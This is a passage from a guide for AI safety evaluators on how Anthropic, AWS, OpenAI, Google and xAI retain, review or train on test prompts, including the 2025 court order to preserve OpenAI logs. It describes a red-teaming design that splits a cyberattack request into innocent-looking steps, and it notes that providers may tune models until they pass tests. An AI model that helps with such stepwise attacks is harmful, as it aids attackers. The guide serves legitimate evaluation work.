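Agent tests need similar care because ZDR does not cover Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs programs on the company's servers and keeps the data for up to 30 days, or its hosted agent service, which keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. ZDR can cover the tools that let a model use a command line, edit files or operate a computer, because those run on the customer's own machines. Building the test environment on those machines takes more work, but it keeps the files and the simulated company off Anthropic's servers, except for whatever the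 model has to read.

### Who holds the data on Amazon Bedrock

Evaluators can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to many companies' models. Published accounts conflict on what Bedrock does with Fable prompts, mostly because the arrangement has changed.

When Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers could use it only in a mode called `provider_data_share`. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the mode sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Until then, no model's maker had seen Bedrock customers' prompts. Security researcher Chris Farris objected that this neutrality was the reason to use Bedrock at all, and that without it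 customers were buying Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

The models were available for three days before Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive. Lutkus (2026) noted in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that access returned on 1 July with the retention rule still in force.

AWS no longer shares this data with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention*, which covers Fable 5.2, describes a replacement mode called `aws_review`, in which AWS keeps prompts and outputs within its own systems for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them. Anthropic's current documentation also states that the retained data stays with the cloud provider. The old mode remains as a legacy setting, but AWS shares nothing under it today. An account that still has it gives AWS a broader permission than AWS uses, so a cautious team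 would switch to `aws_review`.

AWS is less clear about how much of the text its staff may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which names Fable 5 and 5.1, limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. In newer guidance, AWS says it may review data from any request. Evaluators should plan for the broader policy.

Bedrock's setting can also be applied more narrowly than Anthropic's. A customer can limit `aws_review` to one project, at least on the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints, and it affects only models that require review. If the team runs Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.8 in the same project, AWS retains the Fable prompts but not the Opus ones. The setting applies to one geographical region at a time. If the customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processed it.

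Product names can mislead evaluators about which company handles their data. "Claude Platform on AWS" is a separate service from Bedrock, and Anthropic handles the retained data there. Google Cloud offers a Google-managed version of Claude, where the data stays with Google, and an Anthropic-managed version that follows Anthropic's own policy. On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the data, so evaluators should not expect Microsoft to keep their Claude prompts from Anthropic as it keeps Azure prompts from OpenAI.

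### Testing Fable 5.2 on harmful requests

Now suppose the team wants to know whether Fable 5.2 will help with a cyberattack if the request comes in small, innocent-looking steps. It has ZDR and writes 300 scenarios, most of which end with a plainly harmful request. Its choices look like this:

| Set-up | Text that no classifier flags | Text that a classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| The team's existing ZDR workspace | The API refuses the request | The API refuses the request |
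| A new workspace with 30-day retention | Anthropic keeps it for at least 30 days | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, and approved staff may read it |
| Temporary ZDR, if Anthropic approves | Anthropic does not store it | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years |
| EFS, if Anthropic approves | The team stores it for 30 days | The team stores it and gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert |
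| Amazon Bedrock with `aws_review` | AWS keeps it for up to 30 days | AWS keeps it for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read it |

The right-hand column matters most for this study because classifiers are designed to catch requests like these. If the team uses the new workspace and runs everything on 7 December 2026, Anthropic should delete the unflagged text soon after 6 January 2027. It could keep the flagged text until December 2028 and the scores until December 2033. If the paper comes out in March 2027, Anthropic's reviewers could have had access to the most important prompts for three months before publication.

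Anthropic may also keep more than the sentence that triggered a flag, because it reserves the right to retain the inputs and outputs of a flagged "chat or session". In a test that builds up over ten messages, the script normally resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a flagged final request contains the whole scenario, including the harmless-looking steps that made the design clever.

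Temporary ZDR would protect only the control scenarios, which contain nothing alarming. Anthropic could still keep the harmful scenarios for as long as it could in the new workspace. Anthropic may also withdraw temporary ZDR in response to misuse, so the team could lose it if a run looks like an attack.

On paper, EFS offers the most protection, because the text stays in the team's own storage. However, Anthropic reserves a general right to keep flagged content even when a customer has ZDR, and it presents EFS as a form of ZDR. It has also said that it keeps no copy of a conversation once the text reaches the customer's storage. The real-time classifiers run before that point, so a team approved for EFS should ask before the experiment starts whether a flag from them lets Anthropic keep its own copy.

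Fable's safeguards may also interfere with the test, because they can redirect some cybersecurity requests to an Opus model. The team might therefore apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for legitimate work. Under the April 2026 version of the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with ZDR were not eligible and had to talk to a sales representative. If that still holds, an evaluator who wants fewer blocks has to let Anthropic store more data. A team testing the safeguards themselves has no reason to apply, since it wants them left on.

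Bedrock is probably the best remaining option for a team that can't get EFS. It needs no special approval from Anthropic, the text does not go to the company whose model is being tested, and AWS says it keeps flagged text for at most 30 days instead of two years. However, AWS earns money from selling Claude, as Microsoft does from selling OpenAI's models.

The team has reason to be cautious about also asking AWS for ZDR, because the request could bring the team's name to Anthropic's attention. AWS grants ZDR for these models only to customers who are eligible for EFS, and it assesses each account in coordination with Anthropic. AWS has also said that the ZDR exception for Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December 2026.

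If AWS's systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing. It can suspend access if nobody replies, so someone on the team should watch that inbox while the experiment runs.

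## The 2025 court order to preserve OpenAI's logs

The deletion dates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't apply to records that the law requires the company to keep. This exception took effect for OpenAI's API customers without zero data retention (ZDR) in May 2025, when a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep text it would normally have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The lawsuit was unrelated to safety testing, but the order also covered evaluators' prompts, and OpenAI may still have some of them.

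### Why newspapers wanted other people's prompts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, brought similar suits, and the federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The news organisations allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that the models "regurgitate" articles, reproducing them so closely that readers don't need to pay for the originals.

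OpenAI's output logs, which record what users asked and what the models answered, are evidence on the second complaint. The plaintiffs had produced their existing examples of regurgitation themselves. In a filing of 3 June 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused them of hiring experts to manipulate its models, in one case by threatening to kill a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. Logs from ordinary users would show how an average person uses ChatGPT, which the Times had conceded its own examples did not.

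OpenAI had tens of billions of stored ChatGPT conversations, far too many to read, so both sides expected to study a sample. The plaintiffs worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might delete their chats afterwards, and that a sample of the remaining conversations would make regurgitation look rarer than it was.

### What the judge ordered on 13 May

In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users had told it to delete. Wang (2025) wrote in her *Order* that by May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this voluntarily, and that the plaintiffs had suggested in a new letter that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. She directed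 OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until the court decided otherwise.

Wang wrote that the order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. She didn't mention the API's automatic deletion of logs after 30 days, but her wording covers those logs because it includes any that would otherwise be deleted.

OpenAI could probably comply with the order without breaking its contracts with API customers. It had promised on its privacy page to remove API inputs and outputs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and the order created such a requirement. Evaluators who overlooked that exception would have underestimated how long OpenAI would keep records of their tests.

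### Whose traffic OpenAI had to keep

OpenAI listed the affected customers on 5 June in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, to ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or to requests sent to ZDR endpoints.

ZDR endpoints leave no text to preserve, but the exemption depends on the endpoint as well as the customer. ZDR doesn't cover batch jobs, so if the university team had ZDR but sent its 5,000 baseline prompts as a batch, those prompts were not exempt. It is unclear whether OpenAI copied such jobs into the held data. OpenAI told the court only that it was preserving text prompts and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and the API, and that Wang had limited the order to what OpenAI had been able to do so far.

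OpenAI's list doesn't include customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM). These customers still had to delete their saved exchanges and files themselves, but the order suspended deletion. OpenAI warned that the plaintiffs' demand covered even deleted API content.

Wang confirmed the exemption for ChatGPT Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May. OpenAI had maintained that it did not legally control those logs, according to a later motion by the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). As a result, the order covered a scenario that a university researcher sent through an ordinary API account, but not the same scenario typed into ChatGPT Edu.

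### OpenAI's objections and the court's reasons

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she denied the request on 16 May. OpenAI then took its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case.

On privacy, OpenAI argued that people confide in ChatGPT about illness, money and marriage, that businesses send it trade secrets, and that the order forced OpenAI to ignore users' decisions about their own data. In January, Wang had asked for a legal reason why OpenAI could not keep the deleted chats, not just its reasons for preferring not to. In her second *Order* (2025), she treated that question as settled because OpenAI had since told her it was taking what steps it could to comply. At the 27 May hearing, she repeated that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright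 Case* (2025).

OpenAI estimated that full compliance would take months of engineering work. The public copies of its filings omit the estimated cost. Wang replied that whether the order was proportionate was still an open question. She invited proposals to narrow the order but kept it in force while the two sides argued.

The hardest dispute was over relevance. In its supplemental opposition of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the plaintiffs themselves estimated only 0.006% of the data might matter to their claims. It also said the plaintiffs had no evidence that users who extracted articles were more likely to delete their chats. Wang had raised that possibility with OpenAI in January, giving the example of a user who gets around a paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes their history. She noted that OpenAI's request for reconsideration had not addressed it.

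Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June. His written order, as quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025), refers to reasons he gave aloud in court. He called it a "permissible inference" that some ChatGPT users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

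The judges had a fair point that if a court waits for proof of what the logs contain, the logs will be gone before it can order them preserved. But much of the burden fell on people who had no part in the case and little chance of being heard in it. One outsider asked to join the lawsuit to object to the intrusion on third parties, and the court refused on procedural grounds.

OpenAI's argument was strongest on the API. The theory that users delete chats to hide evidence depends on their being able to choose which chats to delete. API customers can't do this with the standard log, where every entry expires after 30 days. OpenAI added that the API is a tool for developers and that the plaintiffs had never explained why a developer would use it to read the news. Wang nevertheless declined on 27 May to release the API logs from the order, though Stein's inference about ChatGPT users doesn't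 obviously extend to API customers.

A different argument could support the API hold. Even if users had deleted some ChatGPT conversations, the plaintiffs could sample the billions that remained, but without a hold there would never be more than a month of API logs to sample. This argument is stronger for keeping some API logs than for keeping all of them, including a university's 300 scenarios about admitting mistakes.

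### Prompts from April, May and October

Suppose the university team was working in the United States without ZDR and ran a version of its study several times during 2025. The table applies the ordinary 30-day limit and then the order to each run, assuming that OpenAI deleted each log on the last permitted day.

| Date the team sent the prompts | Last day for ordinary deletion | Did OpenAI have to keep them? |
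|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 3 May | No, they had gone before the order |
| 14 April | 14 May | Yes |
| 5 May | 4 June | Yes |
| 10 September | 10 October | Probably |
| 6 October | 5 November | No, the duty had ended |

Surprisingly, the order covered the 14 April run, although Wang issued it a month later. It applied to everything still in the log when she issued it, which went back to about 13 April. A team could therefore have finished its experiment before the order existed and still had its prompts kept. OpenAI published its list of affected customers on 5 June, a day after the May prompts should have been deleted.

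These dates broadly match OpenAI's update of 22 October 2025, which described the held material as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The April start would be expected for API logs under the 30-day rule.

The September end date is less certain. OpenAI had to keep whatever it had already set aside by 26 September. If it set API logs aside only when their 30 days were up, the held API data would stop in late August and exclude the 10 September prompts. If it copied logs as they came in, the data would run to 26 September. "April–September" fits the second reading better, though the phrase also covers ChatGPT chats, which users can delete at any time, so the September data may be only chats. The team should assume that OpenAI kept its September prompts.

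### How the duty ended

OpenAI and the plaintiffs eventually agreed to end the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). From 26 September, the team's API prompts returned to the ordinary retention schedule.

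OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If a team in Edinburgh had sent its prompts on 5 May, OpenAI no longer had to keep them, but it still had to keep the American team's. OpenAI did not announce a date by which it would delete the European data. The agreement also doesn't define where a request originates. If the Edinburgh team had run its script on a rented server in Virginia, OpenAI might have counted the traffic as American.

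The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep saving new logs from a small group of accounts associated with about ninety web domains that the plaintiffs identified, wherever those accounts are located. Judging by their names, most of the domains are small news sites, and none is an obvious home for AI safety research. The plaintiffs can request more domains, and OpenAI has agreed to discuss such requests in good faith. The agreement did not change the parties' general duties under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, so OpenAI could still face penalties for losing logs that it should have kept.

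### Who could read the held text

The order required OpenAI to keep the text but not to give it to anyone. OpenAI says it stored the text in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. It also says the order did not change its rules on training.

If OpenAI kept to this, fewer of its staff could read the held copy of an experiment than could read the ordinary 30-day log. The hold kept the text for longer without letting more people see it, so it added little risk for teams mainly worried about OpenAI patching a failure before publication. It is a more serious problem for the owner of a private test set, because an extra copy with no deletion date could later be stolen or obtained through a court order.

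OpenAI stated in October 2025 that it would not turn the held data over to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time", though a further order could change that. A protective order limits who can see any material that a court orders disclosed in this case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reported that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts could see user conversations, after OpenAI had removed identifying details, and that they could not use them commercially. An evaluator's questions would still be readable after names were removed.

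### The 20 million conversations were a separate demand

News coverage in late 2025 often concerned another dispute in the same lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Wang ordered it to do so, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

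No API experiment should be in that sample. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI said the sample consisted of randomly chosen consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and that API customers were not affected. The sample cannot overlap with the API logs held under the preservation order, because those begin in April 2025. However, it could include a conversation from a researcher who tested the model by hand in a personal ChatGPT account in 2023.

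In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these too as anonymous ChatGPT conversations, so this order doesn't appear to have affected API customers either.

Stein's reasoning about the 20 million conversations could still matter to evaluators. OpenAI had compared its users' privacy to that of people whose phones the government taps. Stein found the users' privacy interest weaker because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. Both reasons also apply to tests that an evaluator sends through the API with ordinary logging.

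### What happened to the API logs in 2026

OpenAI has not updated its October 2025 statement about the held data, and there is no public sign that it has since deleted the API portion or handed it over. The lawsuit continues, and in September 2026 the two sides were still filing arguments about whether training on news articles is fair use, as CNA reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The American team should therefore assume that its prompts from May 2025 still exist.

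In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI "destroyed virtually all of its API logs" after the Times sued, and that it kept deleting logs after Wang's order. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Public reports don't yet show a ruling on the motion.

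The claim about API logs could be true even if OpenAI fully obeyed the order, because the 30-day timer would have erased about sixteen months of them between the start of the lawsuit and mid-April 2025. The details of later deletions visible in the public copy of the motion concern ChatGPT conversations, including 5% of those chosen for the sample of 20 million. The copy gives no figure for API logs deleted during the hold, so an evaluator can't rely on the allegation as evidence that the logs of an old test are gone.

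The plaintiffs also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of regurgitation attached to the Times's complaint. Such a search is closer to an evaluator's main worry. The plaintiffs cite a witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf, but the public copy omits the lines that would explain what the search found.

Those examples were effectively test results, since the Times had probed a model for a failure and written up what it found. On this version of events, OpenAI searched its API logs for a particular critic's test prompts after the Times had published them. It had the exact text and was defending itself in court. Finding an unpublished test would be harder because OpenAI would not know which words to look for, though it could start from a known institute's API account. The incident is evidence that OpenAI could search API logs by their content, but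 not that it has looked for a test before publication or acted on one.

### Lawsuits against other providers

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, predicted in June 2025 that the order might drive paying API customers to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden. Switching was reasonable in the short run for an evaluator whose experiment did not need an OpenAI model, but it offers less protection over time because any provider can be sued.

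Anthropic is the closest example of a lawsuit involving another company's user logs. OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those conversations came through Anthropic's API, so this isn't a confirmed case of a court order covering another company's API logs. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he "absolutely" expected similar demands in other suits over chatbot output.

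Future orders may be narrower. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise AI companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a single region, product or group of users. With such a system, OpenAI might have been able to offer the court a month of API logs, or a random fraction of them, instead of all of them.

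A provider may have to suspend deletion even before a court orders it to. Under US law, the duty to keep evidence begins when a company knows, or should know, that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit. The News Plaintiffs want the court to penalise OpenAI partly for letting logs expire between December 2023 and May 2025, when no specific order was in place. If they succeed, the next provider sued over its outputs will have good reason to suspend its 30-day deletion on the first day, and its customers may not hear about it. Before sending a private test set, an evaluator can ask the provider in writing whether a legal hold currently applies to API logs and whether it would tell customers if one began.

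## When research prompts may be used for training

Providers usually may not train models on the prompts they store. OpenAI has excluded API data from training since 1 March 2023, unless the customer explicitly opts in. Anthropic has the same default for commercial customers, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Google makes a similar promise for paid use of its Gemini API. SpaceXSI, formerly called xAI, promises in *Security* never to train on API data without explicit permission.

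Customers can change these defaults, and some providers offer free or cheaper API use to those who do. A research group on a small grant may find such an offer attractive.

### OpenAI's free tokens

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free tokens (the units of text that models read and write, on average a little shorter than a word) to customers who shared their prompts and answers. OpenAI planned to end the programme in February 2025, then extended it to the end of April. It now runs with no end date, though OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before closing it.

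OpenAI's current rules are in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Sharing is off by default, and only an owner of the customer's OpenAI organisation can turn it on, either for every project or for selected ones. Eligible customers who share data get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Customers in usage tiers 1 and 2, generally those who have spent little so far, get a quarter of those amounts.

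If each of the university team's 300 scenarios uses 2,000 tokens, including both question and answer, the whole study would use 600,000 tokens. A team with an established account could run it for free in one day, while a team with a new account would need three.

OpenAI receives all inputs and outputs from a project with sharing enabled, but the free tokens apply only to listed models, up to the GPT-5.6 family, and exclude tool use. If the team tests GPT-6 Astra in that project, it pays full price and still shares the test's inputs and outputs with OpenAI.

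The person who runs the experiment may not know whether its data is shared with OpenAI. A doctoral student can write the script and hold the API key while the lab's director, as organisation owner, controls the data-sharing setting. The student could check the usage dashboard, where OpenAI labels free tokens as "data sharing incentive tier". The label wouldn't appear for a project that shares data without earning free tokens, so asking the director is safer.

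OpenAI uses shared data to identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models, and inform future evaluation and training. It asks customers not to include anything confidential, and customers who share data confirm that they have permission to share it. A team that has borrowed another group's private test set probably doesn't have that permission.

An owner can opt out at any time, but OpenAI describes no way to withdraw data that it has already received. Opting out also would not undo any training already done on the scenarios. ZDR accounts can't opt in, so a director who wants to rule out opting in later has another reason to apply for ZDR.

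A separate setting covers evaluations and fine-tuning data. OpenAI runs up to seven shared evaluations a week for free, and it discounts the use of models that customers have trained with reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers. Sharing data under this setting can reveal more about a study than sharing prompts and answers, because an evaluation built in OpenAI's hosted feature normally contains the grading instructions and sometimes the correct answers.

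### Google's unpaid API and its discount tier

Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), customers who use the free version of the API must let Google use their prompts and responses to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read and annotate the text. Google first disconnects it from the customer's account and API key, but reviewers can still see the test questions.

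Researchers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the data terms of the paid service even when they pay nothing. Elsewhere, the terms depend on whether the API key belongs to a project with an active billing account. A team with billing on one project could still send all 300 scenarios under the unpaid terms if its key came from another project without billing. Google AI Studio, the web page for trying out prompts, instead counts as paid if the user's account has access to any project with active billing.

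Avoiding the unpaid terms costs very little for a study of this size. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If half of the team's 600,000 tokens are input and half output, the study would cost about $1.35.

Google's *Data logging and sharing* also describes a Contributor Tier, which gives paying customers up to 50% off selected models, including Gemini 4 Argon, in exchange for data. When a customer enables it for a project, Google applies its unpaid terms to that project's traffic on those models. Read literally, those terms would exempt a European customer from the data use but keep the discount. Google can hardly have intended that, so a European team shouldn't rely on it.

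Many evaluators can get the same discount without giving up their data. Google takes 50% off batch jobs and doesn't use paid batch traffic to improve its products. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, qualifies for both discounts. A batch takes longer to return its answers, which rarely matters for 300 fixed questions but would matter for an agent that has to react to each reply.

Researchers can also share data with Google by accident through its logging tools. Since October 2026, Google has turned on logging by default for new projects that have billing enabled and use its main text-generation interface. These logs are for the customer's own use, and Google doesn't train on them. But researchers can group logged exchanges into a dataset for analysis, and Google lets them opt out of contributing the dataset while they are creating it. A researcher who misses this option could share the results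 of the whole study with Google.

### xAI's irreversible opt-in

xAI went further than OpenAI in one respect, because customers who joined its programme could not leave. xAI's *Free Credits* offered $150 of API use a month to teams in eligible countries that shared their API requests and had already spent at least $5. A team's administrator made the choice for everyone on the team. One customer could have several teams, so a lab that regretted opting in could presumably create a new team for later work, but the old one would go on sharing.

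It is unclear whether xAI still runs this programme. X, the social network, now describes another way to earn free xAI credits, based on how much a developer spends on X's own API. xAI's general promise has become stricter. In an older document, *Frequently Asked Questions*, xAI said only that it did not train on customer data "without notice", which would have let it start training after announcing the change, whereas it now requires explicit permission.

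| Offer | Who chooses | Data the provider may use | What the customer gets | Can the customer stop sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, inputs and outputs | An organisation owner | Everything sent or received in enabled projects | Up to 11 million free tokens a day, if eligible | Yes, at any time |
| OpenAI, evaluations and fine-tuning | An organisation owner | Evaluations and training examples in enabled projects | Seven free evaluation runs a week and some discounts | Yes, at any time |
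| Google, unpaid API | Nobody; the terms apply automatically outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | All prompts and responses | Free use of some models | Yes, by using a project with active billing |
| Google, Contributor Tier | The customer, for each project | Traffic on the selected models | Up to 50% off | Google gives no explicit rule |
| xAI, free credits | A team administrator | All of the team's API requests | $150 of credit a month | No |

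### Feedback buttons and partner programmes

A researcher can also release a single conversation through a feedback button. In OpenAI's Playground, once an owner enables the feedback feature, members of the organisation see a thumbs-down button that lets them send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including any files they uploaded.

Clicking Anthropic's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the company the entire conversation. Anthropic removes the user and customer IDs, and may then use the conversation for research or to train models. Owners of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off for everyone, which seems sensible for any group that designs tests. Scripts that call the API have no such buttons, so the risk comes mostly from testers trying out prompts by hand, who might well click thumbs-down when Claude fails in an interesting way.

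Commercial customers can also join Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Members contribute data such as sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* A university department that joined would need to keep its safety experiments out of those sessions to avoid contributing them.

### The same scenario typed into a subscription

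If a member of the university team sends a scenario to OpenAI through the lab's paid API key with sharing switched off, OpenAI may not train on it. If another member types the same scenario into a personal ChatGPT Plus account, OpenAI may train on it unless the user has turned training off or used Temporary Chat, which saves no history. Both services are paid, but OpenAI treats ChatGPT Plus as a service for individuals and the API as a service for businesses.

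One opt-out may not cover everything a subscriber does. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that Codex, its coding agent, has separate controls for training on a user's full coding environment, and that changing the ChatGPT settings doesn't affect them. Someone who builds a test environment in Codex should therefore check both sets of controls.

For Claude Code, Anthropic's rules on training use depend on the account the researcher logs in with. The consumer rules apply to Free, Pro and Max accounts, while the commercial default applies to commercial accounts, even if the prompts and the model are identical.

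Google treats data from its consumer Gemini app much like data from its unpaid API. It has human reviewers for this data and uses it to maintain and improve its services, including the generative models behind them (Google, 2026). Grok's Build mode, which makes apps from a user's instructions, has an "improve the model" setting that controls whether SpaceXSI may use the sessions for that purpose.

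The API is more practical for a study that needs hundreds of repeated runs, so personal accounts matter mostly for the early prompts a researcher tries by hand at home.

### Flagged conversations after an opt-out

A jailbreak test run in a personal Claude account may be used for training even if the user has turned training off. Anthropic lists text "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" as a source of training data, separately from text that users have opted in. Clicking a feedback button could also allow the conversation to be used for training despite the opt-out.

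Anthropic's published guidance for commercial customers contains no equivalent exception for flagged text. It lists only feedback, an explicit opt-in and the partner programme as routes into training. But Anthropic does not explicitly limit its general list of training sources to consumer accounts, which leaves some doubt about whether flagged API traffic could be used. Teams whose prompts are likely to trigger the classifiers should check their contract, which should settle the matter, and ask Anthropic to confirm the answer in writing.

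Anthropic may keep flagged API text for up to two years, but this doesn't settle whether the company may train on it. Anthropic could use the text to investigate an account without using it for training.

### Training Claude and training a filter

"Training" can also refer to training either a general model or a misuse classifier. If a provider trains a general model such as Claude on the university team's scenarios about admitting mistakes, this contaminates the team's later tests of that model. A misuse classifier trained on the same scenarios can learn to block them.

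The team's other study splits a request for help with a cyberattack into small, innocent-looking steps. A provider could label those conversations as hacking and train a classifier on them, which might then stop similar conversations at the third step instead of the tenth. If the team repeated its test through the public API, the success rate would fall even though the model behind the classifier was as likely to help as before.

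It is not always clear whether a promise not to train "our models" covers classifiers, which are also models. Google promises not to use paid prompts to improve its products, but it logs them to detect and prevent breaches of its usage policy, and training a better detector could arguably count as prevention. Anthropic says it uses training material partly to build tools that detect harmful content, and that it may use the same material at several stages. Flagged text from a consumer account could therefore in principle help train both Claude and the filter around it. None of these terms is evidence that a provider has trained either kind of system on an evaluator's prompts.

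An evaluator could ask the provider whether it uses API text to train any classifier or to test new models internally. Internal testing can spoil a test even if the questions never enter the training data, because the company can repeatedly adjust a model until it passes.

### What researchers exposed in ChatGPT's first year

Researchers have sent large amounts of test data to OpenAI on terms that allowed training, mostly through the consumer website. The best evidence is *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. The review searched five databases and the proceedings of major conferences, and it included preprints because OpenAI receives the data whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

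The search produced 255 papers, of which 212 were relevant. The reviewers then worked out how each team had accessed the model, because OpenAI's policy at the time allowed training on text from the ChatGPT website but not from the API. When a team had used both, the reviewers went through earlier drafts of the paper to estimate how much text had gone through the website. They found no sign that any team had opted out of training.

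Ninety papers had used the website. That is about 42% of the 212 relevant papers, not of the 255 that the abstract mentions. Between them, the 90 papers exposed roughly 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The team classed 142 datasets as highly exposed, meaning that researchers had sent more than 95% of the material. (The totals for the four levels of exposure add up to 265, so there is a small inconsistency somewhere, but it doesn't change the picture.)

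Two of the datasets concerned AI safety and ethics, and researchers had exposed between half and 95% of each. Other researchers had written their own questions and did not publish all of them. Balloccu and colleagues point out that in those cases OpenAI may be the only organisation besides the researchers that has the data. Several teams also gave ChatGPT the correct answers, either as worked examples or so that it could grade other answers.

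The 4.7 million figure is an estimate. It could be too high because the reviewers assumed that a paper used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. Many teams reported using unofficial programs to enter data into the website automatically, which makes such a large total more plausible. Other gaps lower the total. The review could not count unpublished experiments or prompts that researchers tried on the website before moving to the API. It also left out older GPT-3 experiments, although OpenAI's policy before 1 March 2023 allowed the company to train on API data too.

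OpenAI received the material and its terms allowed the company to train on it, but these numbers don't show that it did so or that any score rose as a result. Balloccu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT improved on a test after researchers had exposed the questions and OpenAI had updated the model. Training on the exposed questions could explain the improvement, but an update can improve a model for many other reasons. Balloccu and colleagues left direct experiments on the effect for future work.

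Training on research prompts could plausibly affect a model's test performance even if the prompts don't include the answers. A researcher's prompt contains both the question and instructions for the task, and one study found that training on such text improved performance without any correct answers attached. Ordinary filters might also miss these prompts, because researchers often reword or shorten test questions, so the text no longer matches the published version.

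Most of the exposure happened before OpenAI released the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, and use of the website fell quickly afterwards. Some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free. OpenAI's offer of free tokens has since created a similar temptation for API users.

The study would be harder for a reviewer to repeat today. In 2023, a reviewer who knew that a team had used the API could tell that OpenAI's terms excluded its data from training by default, and OpenAI did not yet offer customers free tokens in exchange for sharing data. Now two teams can use the same model through the same API, and only one of them may have kept its questions out of the data shared with OpenAI. Balloccu and colleagues ask researchers to report any exposure of this kind, which they could do with one sentence in the methods section stating the account type and its data-sharing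 setting.

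## Private test sets sent to the companies they test

Readers can use a report of exposure in a methods section to judge which results to doubt, but reporting it doesn't keep any questions secret. Many test owners rely on a private test set for secrecy. Keeping questions off the public web stops a company from collecting them by accident when it gathers training text, but the company can still receive them during a test.

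A test set therefore stops being secret from a provider the first time the testers run it through that provider's API. If the university team sends its 300 scenarios to Claude through Anthropic's API, Anthropic receives all of them, while OpenAI and Google receive none. Once the team has tested every major company's models, every company it ranks has received the "private" set, although it is still hidden from other academics.

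### Questions, answers and training

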